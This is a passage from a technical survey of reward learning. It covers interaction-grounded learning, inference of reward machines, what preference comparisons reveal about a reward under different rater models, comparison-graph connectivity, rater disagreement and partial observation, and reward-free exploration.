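The product is also positive when both factors are negative. The decoder then treats good reactions as bad and bad ones as good, and the policy does worse than the baseline. For example, suppose a user gives a command in a language that a home assistant can't interpret. The assistant can switch on the lamp, the radio or the heater, and the user responds with a tap on the table or a hum.

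| Action | Reaction | Reward if a tap means approval | Reward if a hum means approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Tap | 1 | 0 |
| Radio | Hum | 0 | 1 |
| Heater | Hum | 0 | 1 |
| Average for a random choice | | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Both readings fit the recordings equally well, no matter how many rounds the assistant plays. The same sign ambiguity arises when an observer can't tell an agent that maximises r from one that minimises −r.

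Xie and colleagues break the tie by assuming that random actions usually fail. If the decoder counts taps as rewards, the best policy gets a tap every time and random play gets one a third of the time, so the score is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. If it counts hums as rewards, the score is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The algorithm therefore chooses taps. Formally, they assume that (V(π) − V(π₀))(m₁ − m₀) exceeds V(π₀) by some fixed margin for the best policy and decoder. With a perfect decoder, the best policy must therefore earn more than twice as much as the baseline.

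With only two devices, both readings score 1/2, so the tie remains. If the user had been happy with either the radio or the heater, the algorithm would learn to switch on the lamp, the only wrong choice. Nobody could detect this error from the recordings, so the engineer has to know in advance that success is rare.

In the experiment of Xie and colleagues, the learner sees a handwritten digit and guesses which one it is. A correct guess produces a picture of a one, and a wrong guess a picture of a zero. After 60,000 random guesses, the learner classified 82.2% of digits correctly. A learner that saw the reward of each guess reached 85.6%, and one that saw the correct answers reached 90.6%. The gap between the first two accuracies is smaller than the variation between the 16 runs, so in this easy case the missing rewards reduced accuracy only slightly.

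Here the learner could also have sorted the pictures into two groups without looking at the contexts, but that doesn't work in general. Suppose a correct guess produces a picture of a seven and a wrong guess produces a picture of a random other digit. Random guesses are correct a tenth of the time, so all ten digits appear equally often, as they would if a three marked success instead. The learner can tell which digit marks success only from how the pictures relate to the contexts and actions.

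### Reactions that depend on the action

If a brain implant records a person's response to a number on a screen, the signal reflects the number as well as the person's approval. In 2022, Xie and colleagues therefore allowed the reaction to depend on both the reward and the action. They still required the reaction to be independent of the context given the reward and the action, so all users have to react alike to the same action and reward.

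The earlier objective can fail badly here. Suppose there are ten contexts and ten actions, with one correct action in each context. The reaction is the action's number, plus one if the action was correct. Always choosing action 1 then produces the reaction "1" nine times out of ten, so a decoder that counts "1" as success gives this useless policy a high score. The best policy produces all ten numbers equally often, just as random play does, so no decoder gives it a score above zero.

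The 2022 algorithm treats each action separately. Among rounds with the same action, the action's effect on the reaction is constant, while the reward varies with the context. The algorithm looks for a function of the context and a function of the reaction that vary together as strongly as possible. This splits the reactions to each action into two groups but doesn't show which group means success. With ten actions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label the groups as success or failure.

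To choose among them, Xie and colleagues assume that, for each action, they know whether some baseline policy's average reward when taking that action is above or below 1/2. A policy that picks actions at random meets this condition if no action is correct in more than half of the contexts. If the decoder then labels an action successful more than half the time under that policy, the algorithm flips the decoder's labels for that action.

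They tested this on simulated brain scans built from real human data. A person imagines a seven, an eight or a nine, and the learner displays its guess. The next scan combines the person's response to seeing that number with their judgement of whether it matches the one they imagined. With 1% noise, the new method guessed correctly 89.1% of the time, against 32.6% for the 2021 method, which is no better than chance. With 10% noise, the new method's accuracy fell to 64.3%.

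The extra freedom means the new method needs more data. It averaged 35.7% on 271 classification datasets, compared with 58.0% for a learner given the rewards. On the 83 largest datasets, the averages were closer, at 50.1% and 58.4%.

### Reactions that differ between users

Users of recommendation systems differ in how they express satisfaction. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, cite a study in which people clicked on news articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. Their method allows the reaction to depend on the reward and the context, which includes the user. The action may affect the reaction only through the reward, so each user has to show satisfaction in the same way for all items.

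A learner now can't compare reactions across users, so it tries to predict its own action from the context and the reaction. Suppose a chatbot picks one of five answers at random and only one is good. If the user reacts as they do to good answers, the probability that the chatbot gave the good one rises from 20% to 100%. If the user reacts the other way, each of the four bad answers has a probability of 25%. A reaction that makes one answer much more likely therefore indicates success, whatever form the reaction takes.

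If more than half of random actions earn no reward, a reaction to failure can at most double the probability of any action. Maghakian and colleagues therefore infer a non-zero reward whenever the probability more than doubles. They simulated 100 users with a vocabulary of 100 words, where half the users meant the opposite of what the other half meant. The algorithm cleanly separated both the users and the words into two groups.

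On real production data, Maghakian and colleagues' two-valued method sometimes learned to provoke clearly negative reactions. People ignore most recommendations, so anger can be as rare as delight and predict the action equally well. Maghakian and colleagues therefore added a third reward value, −1, and a list of reactions known to be negative. This works only because someone has already specified what some of the reactions mean.

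*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) supplied the missing guarantee. The guarantee requires that, in every context, the expected rewards of the K actions add up to at most α, where α is less than K/2, and that the best action has an expected reward above α/(K − α). In the chatbot example, α is 1 and the best answer's reward is 1, which is above the required 1/4. Under these conditions, the decoded reward never exceeds the true reward and equals it for the best action, so a policy that maximises one also maximises the other.

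Their test again uses handwritten digits, but a correct guess now produces a picture of the next digit and a wrong guess produces one of the previous digit. A picture of a four means success after a three and failure after a five. After 60,000 rounds, the learner classified 90.3% of new digits correctly. Zhang and colleagues credit part of this to a decoder whose output rises gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping at a threshold. The threshold version reached 89.4%, but a difference of 0.9 points is weak evidence given four runs and a standard deviation of about 4 points.

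### One reaction at the end of a trajectory

All these methods learn from single steps. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends them to trajectories of several steps with one reaction at the end. This extension relies on the assumption that the reaction may depend on the context, the final state and the reward, but not on how the agent got there. The assumption fails if, for example, a user gets the right booking but is visibly irritated by the questions that came before it.

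The algorithm first learns, for each final state, a policy that reaches it as often as possible. It then takes random actions there and learns to predict them from the reactions, as before. This fails in final states where every action has the same expected reward c, because the reactions then carry no information about the action. This can happen when a conversation is beyond rescue or when it can no longer go wrong. The agent cannot distinguish these cases from the reactions, but it must do so to decide whether the state is worth reaching, so the designer must supply c.

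The guarantee is also weaker than for single steps. The average shortfall from the best policy shrinks as T^(−1/4) over T episodes, compared with T^(−1/3) in the 2024 result, so halving it takes about 16 times as many episodes instead of 8. In a synthetic task with three steps and five actions, where reactions had the opposite meaning in 30% of episodes, the average reward approached 0.7 after 40,000 episodes, compared with a best possible 0.729. In two-turn dialogues about restaurant and film bookings, the agent reached 0.95 out of 1.

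### Rewards with a memory

Many tasks depend on the order of events. A robot that should fetch coffee and then deliver it to a desk gets no reward for arriving there empty-handed. A reward machine describes such a task with a finite automaton, whose few nodes serve as its memory. Each state of the environment carries a tag, such as "coffee", "desk" or "nothing". When the agent enters a state, the machine reads the tag, outputs a reward that depends on the tag and the current node, and moves to the next node. The coffee task needs two nodes, "empty-handed" and "carrying".

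Suppose the coffee machine is in the top left cell of the six-cell floor and the desk is in the top right. In the cell between them, the robot usually moves left when empty-handed and right when carrying coffee. An observer who sees neither the nodes nor the rewards can still see that the robot behaves differently in the same cell after different histories, and can infer that those histories led to different nodes.

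Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, use this observation to recover the machine. They assume the observer knows the tags, the transition probabilities, and how an entropy-regularised agent acts in each state after each sequence of tags up to some length. They collect all pairs of tag sequences after which the agent acts differently in the same state.

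Finding the machine then becomes a satisfiability problem, which means deciding whether true-or-false variables can be set to meet a list of logical conditions. Each possible arrow has a variable that is true if a given tag leads from one node to another. Each node must have exactly one outgoing arrow per tag, and the two sequences in each collected pair must end in different nodes. The algorithm starts with one node and adds more until a solution exists. One node is too few for the coffee task, because the two histories would have to end in the same node. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning then finds rewards for the arrows, with the same ambiguity it has for any reward that depends on the current state and action.

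### How much history is enough

Shehab and colleagues prove that the observer only has to watch sequences of length |S|u² to find any difference in the robot's behaviour, where |S| is the number of states and u is an upper bound on the number of nodes. When the true machine and a wrong candidate run side by side on the same history, each step has a current state, a node of the true machine and a node of the candidate, which makes at most |S|u² combinations. A longer history must repeat one of them, and cutting out the loop between the repeats doesn't change where the history ends. So if a long history rules out the candidate, a history within this bound does too.

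In the main example, a robot patrols four rooms in a fixed order on a grid of 16 cells. The machine has four nodes, so the bound is 16 × 4² = 256 steps, but sequences of 6 tags were enough. The solver found six solutions, which were the same machine with its nodes numbered differently. The true machine always satisfies the conditions, so if all the solutions are equivalent, they are equivalent to the true machine and an observer can stop before reaching the bound.

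Under the theorem, the true machine is identified only up to policy equivalence: the recovered machine makes the agent act as it would under the true one after every history in this environment. Another example shows that this can leave much about the rewards undetermined. A robot stacks blocks and should reach configuration a and then b without passing through d. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 forever. If it passes through d, it gets 0.2 once and then nothing. In both cases its later actions don't affect its reward, so it acts at random from then on.

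With four nodes allowed, more than 1,000 machines fit this behaviour. The smallest has three nodes, so success and failure must lead to the same final node and differ only in the rewards given on the way there. This machine predicts the robot's behaviour perfectly, but someone who reads its nodes as stages of the task would conclude that the robot ends up in the same situation either way.

### When the tags are hidden too

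*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) drops the assumption that the observer knows the tags. It adds true-or-false variables for which tag each cell carries, and the solver finds the tags and the arrows together. The same bound of |S|u² now applies to sequences of states.

In the patrol task, histories of up to 9 states gave 36 solutions. All 36 describe the true task and differ only in how three of the nodes and three of the tags are numbered, with 6 possible numberings for each set. In a warehouse task, where a robot alternates between a pick-up and a drop-off point and avoids a danger zone, the method found 12 solutions, again equivalent to each other. It grouped the cells correctly with no input marking any of them as special.

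The number of histories grows exponentially with their length. The patrol task produced 414 million informative pairs, which took up about 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues therefore start with short histories, collect the machines that still fit, and look for longer pairs on which these candidates disagree. Ideally, half of the candidates send the two histories to the same node, and these are ruled out if the agent acts differently after the two histories. If it acts the same way, no candidates are ruled out, because different nodes can produce the same behaviour.

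In the patrol task, this reduced the number of pairs to 292,000 and the running time from about two hours to one. With the larger of the two sample sizes, about 97% of 30 runs had found the 36 correct solutions by length 13. Choosing the extra pairs at random still left 378 candidates on average.

The method needs the exact probability of each action after each history, not just the state trajectories mentioned in the title. The patrol task has 382,000 histories of up to 9 states. An observer with finite recordings would have to estimate these probabilities, and two estimates of the same probability almost never agree exactly. Treating every difference as real could rule out the true machine. Shehab and colleagues leave robustness to finite data for later work.

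### Memory that behaviour never tests

An entropy-regularised agent tries every action after every history. By contrast, Murjani and Patel (2026) prove in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* that data from agents with fixed habits can contain no trace of an automaton's memory. In their setting, the environment itself has a memory and any rewards are visible, but the task of choosing between two automata is similar.

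In their example, an agent in a maze first sees a cue, left or right, and can then wait or run. Under one model, running reveals the cue again. The other model has no memory, and running produces left or right at random. Waiting produces a random signal under both. An agent that always waits passes through every node of the first model's automaton, but the odds between the two models never change, no matter how much data it collects. A proof checked in the Lean language confirms this.

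A single run that produced the opposite of the cue could settle the matter. Murjani and Patel give an algorithm that finds such missing experiments by exploring the pairs of nodes that the two automata can occupy at the same time. It stops at the first pair where some available action would produce different observations under the two models. If no such pair is reachable, more data from the same policy will never help. On all 3,700 pairs of models tested, the algorithm's result matched that of an exhaustive comparison of histories up to a fixed length.

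## What preference labels determine and what they leave open

The trajectories of a robot that moves at random over the six-cell floor give no information about the hidden reward. Now suppose that a person compares pairs of these trajectories, and the learner can repeat any question as often as it likes. Whether the learner can then work out the reward depends on which pairs it may ask about and on how the person turns rewards into answers.

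### Noisy answers to unlimited questions

Skalse and colleagues start with the most favourable case, in which a person compares any two segments of any length that can occur in the environment and answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. The probability of preferring ζ₂ to ζ₁ is σ(β(G(ζ₂) − G(ζ₁))), where β is a known constant that is larger for more consistent raters. These answers identify the reward exactly, except on transitions that can't occur.

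The proof is short. Since segments may have any length, one of them may be empty, with a return of 0. If the other is a single transition with reward R, the person prefers it with probability p = σ(βR), so

R = (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)).

Stepping onto the hot plate gives the robot a total reward 2.5 lower than not stepping. With β = 1, a person would prefer the step about 8% of the time, and the learner can calculate the difference of −2.5 from that rate. If β is unknown, the learner can recover the reward only up to scale.

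Comparisons of whole trajectories from a starting state determine the reward slightly less precisely. They identify it up to potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential k, and up to changes on transitions that the agent can never reach. Such shaping lowers every return by k, so the differences between returns stay the same. If two starting states had different potentials, comparing trajectories from one with trajectories from the other would reveal the shaping. Knowing the exact return of every trajectory would help only slightly, because a learner still couldn't detect shaping with a potential of zero in every starting state. Potential shaping never changes the optimal policies, so noisy comparisons of whole trajectories are enough to find the best policy in the same environment.

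### What order alone misses

Skalse and colleagues prove that a person who never makes mistakes is less informative than one who sometimes does, because the answers of a person who never makes mistakes reveal only the order of the returns.

Suppose three trajectories have returns of 0, 1 and 3 under one reward, and 0, 1 and 1.5 under another. Both rewards rank the trajectories in the same order, so a person who always prefers the higher return would give the same answers under either. The best action can still differ. If the agent must choose between the middle trajectory for certain and a gamble that leads to the worst or the best with equal probability, the gamble has an expected return of 1.5 under the first reward and 0.75 under the second. The agent should therefore gamble under the first reward and take the middle trajectory under the second. The two rewards can be distinguished by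 how often a person chooses each trajectory if that person follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, because they would prefer the best trajectory to the middle one 88% of the time under the first reward and 62% of the time under the second.

How much the preference order leaves open about the reward depends on the environment. If an agent is always in the same state and can choose between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 1 + γ, taking the smaller reward twice gives the same return as taking the larger reward once. A person who makes no mistakes is therefore indifferent between these options, and this tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards. But if an agent gets one positive reward and then zero forever, any positive value for that reward produces the same answers. Skalse and colleagues show that these examples are the two extremes for segments of any length.

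A person who never makes mistakes can still reveal the sizes by comparing gambles. The learner might ask whether a 50/50 gamble between the detour and the ten bumps is better than the straight route for certain. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, such answers determine the returns up to a positive scale factor and an added constant.

| What the person compares | Answers | Changes to the reward that the answers can't reveal |
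|---|---|---|
| Segments of any length | Bradley–Terry, known β | None |
| Whole trajectories from the start | Bradley–Terry, known β | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states |
| Segments of any length | Faultless | Scale; in some environments, any change that keeps the order and leaves zero at zero |
| Whole trajectories from the start | Faultless | The same shaping, scale and, in some environments, more |
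| Gambles over whole trajectories | Faultless | The same shaping and scale |

In every row, the rewards of transitions that can't occur are also undetermined. In the rows for whole trajectories, the rewards of transitions that the agent can't reach are undetermined too. Skalse and colleagues don't have a complete list of what error-free comparisons of whole trajectories leave undetermined.

Noise in the labels helps the learner infer the size of differences in return only if the learner knows the form of the noise. If raters err 10% of the time however large the difference, they choose the better trajectory 90% of the time in every pair, and the labels determine only the order of the returns. The form matters even when errors become rarer as the difference grows. Suppose raters agree 99.9% of the time on one pair and 73% of the time on another. The difference in return is 6.9 times as large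 for the first pair under the logistic function, but 5.0 times as large if errors follow a normal distribution.

Response times can also carry information about the size of a difference in return. People tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference, and *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses this to rank comparisons by strength of preference. It fits returns so that faster answers go with larger differences. It compares response times only within a group, such as the answers of one person, because some people are slower than others. In simulations, it needed 61 to 83% of the data to match ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting, and a control with shuffled times confirmed that the gain came from the response times. But the simulated raters answered faster when the difference was larger, so these experiments don't show how reliable the signal is in real people.

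### Equal-length segments and the cost of a step

The exact result for segments relies on comparisons between segments of different lengths, but people usually compare clips of equal length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this matters. In the paper, a segment's partial return is the sum of the rewards within it, and the partial-return model is the usual assumption that people compare these sums.

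In a task without discounting where each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, any two segments of n steps have a partial return of −n, so a rater who follows the model picks either with probability 0.5. If each step had a reward of +1, both partial returns would be n and the probability would still be 0.5. In general, adding a constant c to every reward adds cn to both partial returns, so no number of labels can determine c, and noise in the labels doesn't help.

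With a reward of −1 per step, the agent should finish as soon as possible, whereas with +1 it should never finish. On the six-cell floor, adding 1 to the reward of each step raises the return of the detour from 3 to 7. A robot that delays entering the goal until its tenth step would now get 10, so delaying becomes optimal.

This doesn't contradict Skalse and colleagues, because their rater also compares one step with two. If each step has a reward of −1, the rater prefers the single step 73% of the time. If each step has a reward of 1, the rater prefers it only 27% of the time. Comparisons of complete episodes can also distinguish such rewards, provided the episodes end at different times. The detour takes two more steps than the straight route, so adding 1 to the reward for each step raises the difference between their returns from 1 to 3. The share of raters' answers that favour the detour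 then rises from 73% to 95%.

If all episodes have the same length, the constant is harmless because it raises every return equally. Knox and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why many researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, give every task a fixed length.

The partial-return model can fail in two more ways. One is that faultless raters reveal which option has the higher return but not by how much, which Knox and colleagues show can mislead an agent even in a deterministic environment. For example, suppose an agent can leave a room in one step with a reward of −10, or in two steps with a reward of −3 each, so it should take two steps. A faultless rater who compares single steps reveals only that the −10 step is worse than the others. The rater would give the same answers if the other two steps had rewards of −7 each, but then the agent should leave in one step.

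Labels on one-step segments carry no information about the discount factor γ, because these segments contain no later rewards to discount. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the learner knows γ.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

The partial-return model also ignores where a segment begins and ends. Suppose that the robot starts at the bottom left and bumps into the wall twice in one segment, while in another it moves up and then right. Both segments have a partial return of −1, but the moves bring the robot closer to its goal. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, which is the return that its actions give up compared with optimal ones:

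regret(ζ) = Σₜ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ,aₜ)].

Each term is the negative of the advantage A*. Without randomness or discounting, the sum telescopes to V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]. If the time limit is far enough away, the best achievable return is 3 from the bottom left and 4 from the top middle. The bumps therefore have a regret of 3 − (−1 + 3) = 1, and the moves have a regret of 3 − (−1 + 4) = 0. The model applies the logistic function to the difference in regret, so it predicts that people prefer the moves 73% of the time.

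The two models agree when both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, again assuming nothing is random. The detour has a regret of 0 and the straight route a regret of 1, so both models predict 73%. Their predictions can differ when the segments are excerpts from episodes or when luck affects the outcome. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has a high partial return, but the regret model still counts it as the bad decision it was.

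Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based labels, on all pairs of segments of a fixed length, identify the set of optimal policies. The labels rank the segments by regret. The lowest possible regret is 0, and a segment reaches it exactly when all its actions are optimal. The top-ranked segments therefore contain every optimal action in every state, which is enough to list the optimal policies. The proof uses only the ranking, so it also covers raters who never make mistakes, and the learner doesn't need to know the discount factor.

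This conclusion is weaker than what Skalse and colleagues show for segments of any length, because it gives the optimal policies in one environment and not the reward itself. It also requires more of the rater, since someone who can judge regret exactly must already know the best action in each state and could have told the robot what to do. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is less plausible in areas where people have less expertise.

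Most algorithms assume that people judge by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret instead, such an algorithm learns an approximation of the optimal advantage function, A*, and treats it as the reward. A perfect approximation would do no harm in the same environment. The best action in each state would have a reward of 0 and every other action a negative reward, so the agent would maximize its return by choosing the best action every time. A* is the original reward after potential shaping with V* as the potential.

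However, errors can create a loop with a positive total reward, which the agent may repeat instead of reaching its goal. This can easily happen when the compared segments have equal length, because the preferences then don't fix the zero point. On the robot's floor, a bump against the wall has an advantage of −0.5. If the learner overestimates every value by 0.6, each bump earns 0.1 and each good move 0.6, so the robot gains by delaying its arrival. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend skipping the planning step and choosing the action with the highest learned value in each state. A constant error doesn't change which action that is.

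### How people compare segments

In 2022, Knox and colleagues also tested which model describes people better. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk learned to steer a delivery van across a grid of 100 cells. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50, while road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the reward of each step by a dollar or two. The researchers taught the subjects these amounts, and so knew which reward the labels should reflect. Each subject compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 labels from 50 subjects.

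The regret model predicted held-out labels with a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for coin flips. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual answer, so the typical probabilities were about 57%, 54% and 50%. The regret model describes the labels better, but neither model predicts single answers well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still favoured segments that improved the van's position, which is more direct evidence for the regret model.

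The researchers then learned rewards from the labels and computed the best policy for each. With about 180 labels or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With roughly 18 to 90 labels, the regret model did so more often. The study used a single task and unusually well-informed raters, so the regret model's advantage may not hold in tasks where people can't easily tell good decisions from bad ones.

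Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's answers fit a chosen preference model, using the same kind of delivery task. They displayed each segment's partial return or regret next to it, and both displays moved people's answers towards the corresponding model (p < 0.01, with 39 to 43 subjects per group). Computing these values requires already knowing the reward, so the experiment only shows that people can be influenced.

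Teaching people beforehand to calculate either partial return or regret also shifted their answers towards the corresponding model, with 10 subjects per group. When people were trained on the delivery task and then asked about a different game, the training still shifted answers towards partial return, but not towards regret. The researchers suspect that calculating regret was too tiring. The untrained subjects were already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

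The easiest method was to change the question subjects were asked. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted answers slightly towards partial return (p < 0.05). Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect, though a study with 9 subjects per group could easily miss a small one.

Labels that fit a preference model more closely don't necessarily produce a better reward. The subjects who had learned to judge partial return followed that model much more closely than the control group, yet the rewards learned from their labels led to near-optimal driving less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identification problems of partial return. Because the van's trips vary in length, even labels that follow partial return perfectly may not determine the penalty for each step.

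### Why comparisons must connect

In practice, a learner has answers for only some pairs of trajectories. These comparisons form a graph whose nodes are trajectories, with an edge between any two that have been compared. If the graph has two separate parts, adding 10 to every return in one part changes none of the predicted answers, so the labels don't determine which part contains the best trajectory. If the graph is connected, the learner can compare any two trajectories by adding up the differences in return along a path between them.

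Errors also add up along a path. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat the graph as an electrical network in which each comparison is a wire with a resistance of 1. For n items, the error in the estimated difference between items i and j is, up to a constant factor, at most

√(Rᵢⱼ log n) + (log n)²/λ₂.

Rᵢⱼ is the resistance of the whole network between i and j, and λ₂ is the spectral gap, which is small if the graph is easy to cut into two large parts. The bound holds with high probability for large n if the true scores stay within a fixed range and λ₂ grows faster than (log n)².

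For example, suppose ten trajectories form a chain and people compare each neighbouring pair 100 times. The two ends are nine links apart, and each link has a resistance of 1/100, so the resistance between them is 9/100. Spreading the same 900 comparisons evenly over all 45 pairs reduces it to 1/100, which makes the first term of the bound a third as large.

The preference labels must also connect the trajectories in both directions. Han and colleagues cite a 1957 result that the maximum-likelihood scores are finite only if no group of items wins every comparison with the rest. If the detour has never lost a comparison, raising its fitted return always makes the data more probable, so the estimate increases without limit.

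Linear rewards relax the need for a connected graph, because all trajectories share the same weights. Take three pairs on the six-cell floor that have no trajectory in common:

- The detour against the straight route, with a feature difference of (2, −1, 0).
- Arriving at the goal after six steps against arriving after eight, both avoiding the hot plate, with a difference of (−2, 0, 0).
- Arriving after ten steps, again avoiding the hot plate, against ten bumps, with a difference of (0, 0, 1).

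These three differences are linearly independent, so noisy answers about the three pairs determine all three weights. The learner can then compare any two trajectories, including ones that nobody has judged.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend the idea to any class of score functions. Take two candidate functions f and g, and measure how much they disagree about the pairs that people compared. Divide this by how much they disagree about the items on which the learner will use its scores:

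λ = min over f and g of E[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var(f − g),

where Δf is the difference in f between the two items of a compared pair. The connectivity λ is zero if two candidates agree on all compared pairs but differ where it matters. For linear rewards, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of the features.

The second quantity in their analysis is the margin, the true difference in score between two items. An estimate puts a pair in the wrong order only if its error exceeds the margin. Pukdee and colleagues show that, for any threshold k, the share of correctly ordered pairs is at least

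(share of pairs with a margin of at least k) − C/(k²λ),

where C shrinks as the number of labels grows. Low connectivity therefore does little damage if all margins are large, and small margins need either high connectivity or many labels.

In their simulations with 16 items, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. They also trained reward models for chatbot answers on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, and tested them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback. Training on UltraFeedback gave an accuracy of 82.2%. The dataset with the highest connectivity, SHP, reached 78.4% despite having the smallest margins. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF had larger margins but much lower connectivity, and reached only 74.0% and 74.8%. Four datasets can't establish a general relationship, and HH-RLHF gave slightly lower accuracy than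 PKU-SafeRLHF despite having almost four times the connectivity and a slightly larger margin. Some algorithms choose the pairs themselves to make the labels informative.

### When no scores fit the answers

One can check the Bradley–Terry model against preference data. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, then under the model A's return exceeds B's by 1 and B's exceeds C's by 1. A's return therefore exceeds C's by 2, so people should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they do so only 80% of the time, no set of returns fits all three percentages.

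Pukdee and colleagues give a condition for when scores exist. For any two items y and y', the number of times y beats y' divided by the number of times it loses must equal h(y)/h(y'), where h is a positive function of a single item. The condition holds automatically if whoever built the dataset drew the winners from one source and the losers independently from another. An item's score is then the logarithm of how many times likelier it is to come from the source of winners than from the source of losers. So a good fit doesn't show that the scores reflect what people want. If an engineer labels every clip of a trained agent as better than every clip of an untrained one, the model fits perfectly, and the scores measure how typical a clip is of the trained agent. The condition can fail if somebody produces each winner by editing the loser.

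Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no scores fit exactly, standard training still converges to the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones. They measure closeness by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. The result therefore depends on which questions the learner asked.

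Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the three fitted scores are equal. If nobody compares C with A, the scores rank A first, and if nobody compares A with B, they rank B first. More labels on the same pairs would increase the learner's confidence in its ranking without changing it.

To test the theorem, Pukdee and colleagues altered simulated preferences so that no scores could fit them exactly, but the same scores still fit best. With 131,072 labels, the learned scores approached the same target as before. The predicted probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 when the model was true. Adding more labels could not remove all of that error.

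### Labellers who disagree

When raters disagree, their pooled labels can violate the model even if each rater follows it perfectly. Suppose half the raters assign returns of 4, 2 and 0 to trajectories A, B and C, and the other half have no preference and answer at random. In the pooled labels, A beats B and B beats C 69% of the time each. From these rates, the model predicts that A beats C 83% of the time, but the actual rate is 74%. The fitted difference in return between A and C is about 1.3 if raters compare all pairs equally often, and 1.6 if they compare only A with B and B with C. Averaging the two groups' returns would give a difference of 2.

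Pooling labels may also obscure what raters disagree about. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) credit Qin and colleagues with proving that pairwise comparisons can't identify the different types of rater in a population, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three items.

Anonymous pairwise comparisons can leave open which option is a compromise that nobody ranks last. In one town, half the people rank A over B over C, and the other half rank them in reverse. In a second town, half the people rank B over A over C, and the other half rank them in reverse. Everybody's second choice is B in the first town and A in the second. But if each person anonymously compares one pair of options, every pair splits evenly in both towns, so the learner can't tell the towns apart.

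Asking each person to rank all three options would distinguish the two towns. In this example, so would two answers from the same person, as long as the learner records who gave them. In the town where B is the compromise, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in the other town nobody holds both preferences. Dataset builders who discard the raters' identities can therefore lose information they have already paid for.

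### Labellers who see only part of what happened

All the results above assume that raters know everything about a trajectory that affects its return. A rater who watches through a camera, or reads a summary, can only compare expected returns given what they saw. If two trajectories look the same to the rater, the rater is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the reward is.

Suppose the rater sees only the cell where the six-cell robot ends up. The detour and the straight route both end at the goal, so the rater has no basis for choosing between them. A hot plate with a penalty of 2,000 would produce the same labels as one with a penalty of 2.

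Showing the rater more of the trajectory can make the learned reward worse. If the rater also sees a clock and assumes that the robot stayed off the hot plate, the straight route seems to have a return of −1 + 5 = 4, while the detour has a return of 3. The rater then prefers the straight route 73% of the time, whereas with full information they would prefer the detour 73% of the time. A learner that has the full trajectories infers that 2θ₁ − θ₂ = −1. The weights (−0.5, 0, 5) satisfy this equation and put no penalty on the hot plate. An agent that optimises them will walk straight across it, and more labels from the same rater will reinforce the mistake.

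Another rater with the same view might work out from the floor plan that nobody can reach the goal in two steps without crossing the plate, and would then prefer the detour 73% of the time. The two raters want the same thing and see the same picture, but they draw different conclusions from it and so give opposite labels. To recover the reward from either rater's labels, the learner has to know what that rater saw and what they believed about what they didn't see.

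## Exploring an environment without a reward

A person can compare only recorded trajectories, so in the scheme of Zhan and colleagues the agent has to explore before anyone answers a question, without a reward to guide it. Wandering at random would be enough on the six-cell floor, but in larger environments it can take exponentially long to reach a distant corner. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out how an agent can explore more efficiently and how many trajectories it needs.

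### Two phases

In the exploration phase, the agent runs K episodes and records a trajectory of states and actions from each, but receives no rewards. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and has to compute an ε-optimal policy from the recorded trajectories, without acting in the environment again. With high probability, the same trajectories must work for every reward function, even one that an adversary chooses after seeing them.

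Jin and colleagues had in mind engineers who adjust a reward by trial and error and would otherwise need new data after every change. Preference labels create a similar need because a reward fitted to them depends on which trajectories people compared, and therefore on the recordings. A guarantee for one reward fixed in advance wouldn't cover it. REGIME's first step uses this kind of reward-free exploration.

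Below, S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the horizon. The reward for each step lies between 0 and 1. The robot has S = 6, A = 4 and H = 10.

### States that are hardly reachable

An agent can't collect equally good data about every state, because some states are nearly unreachable under any policy. Jin and colleagues call a state δ-significant at step h if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ.

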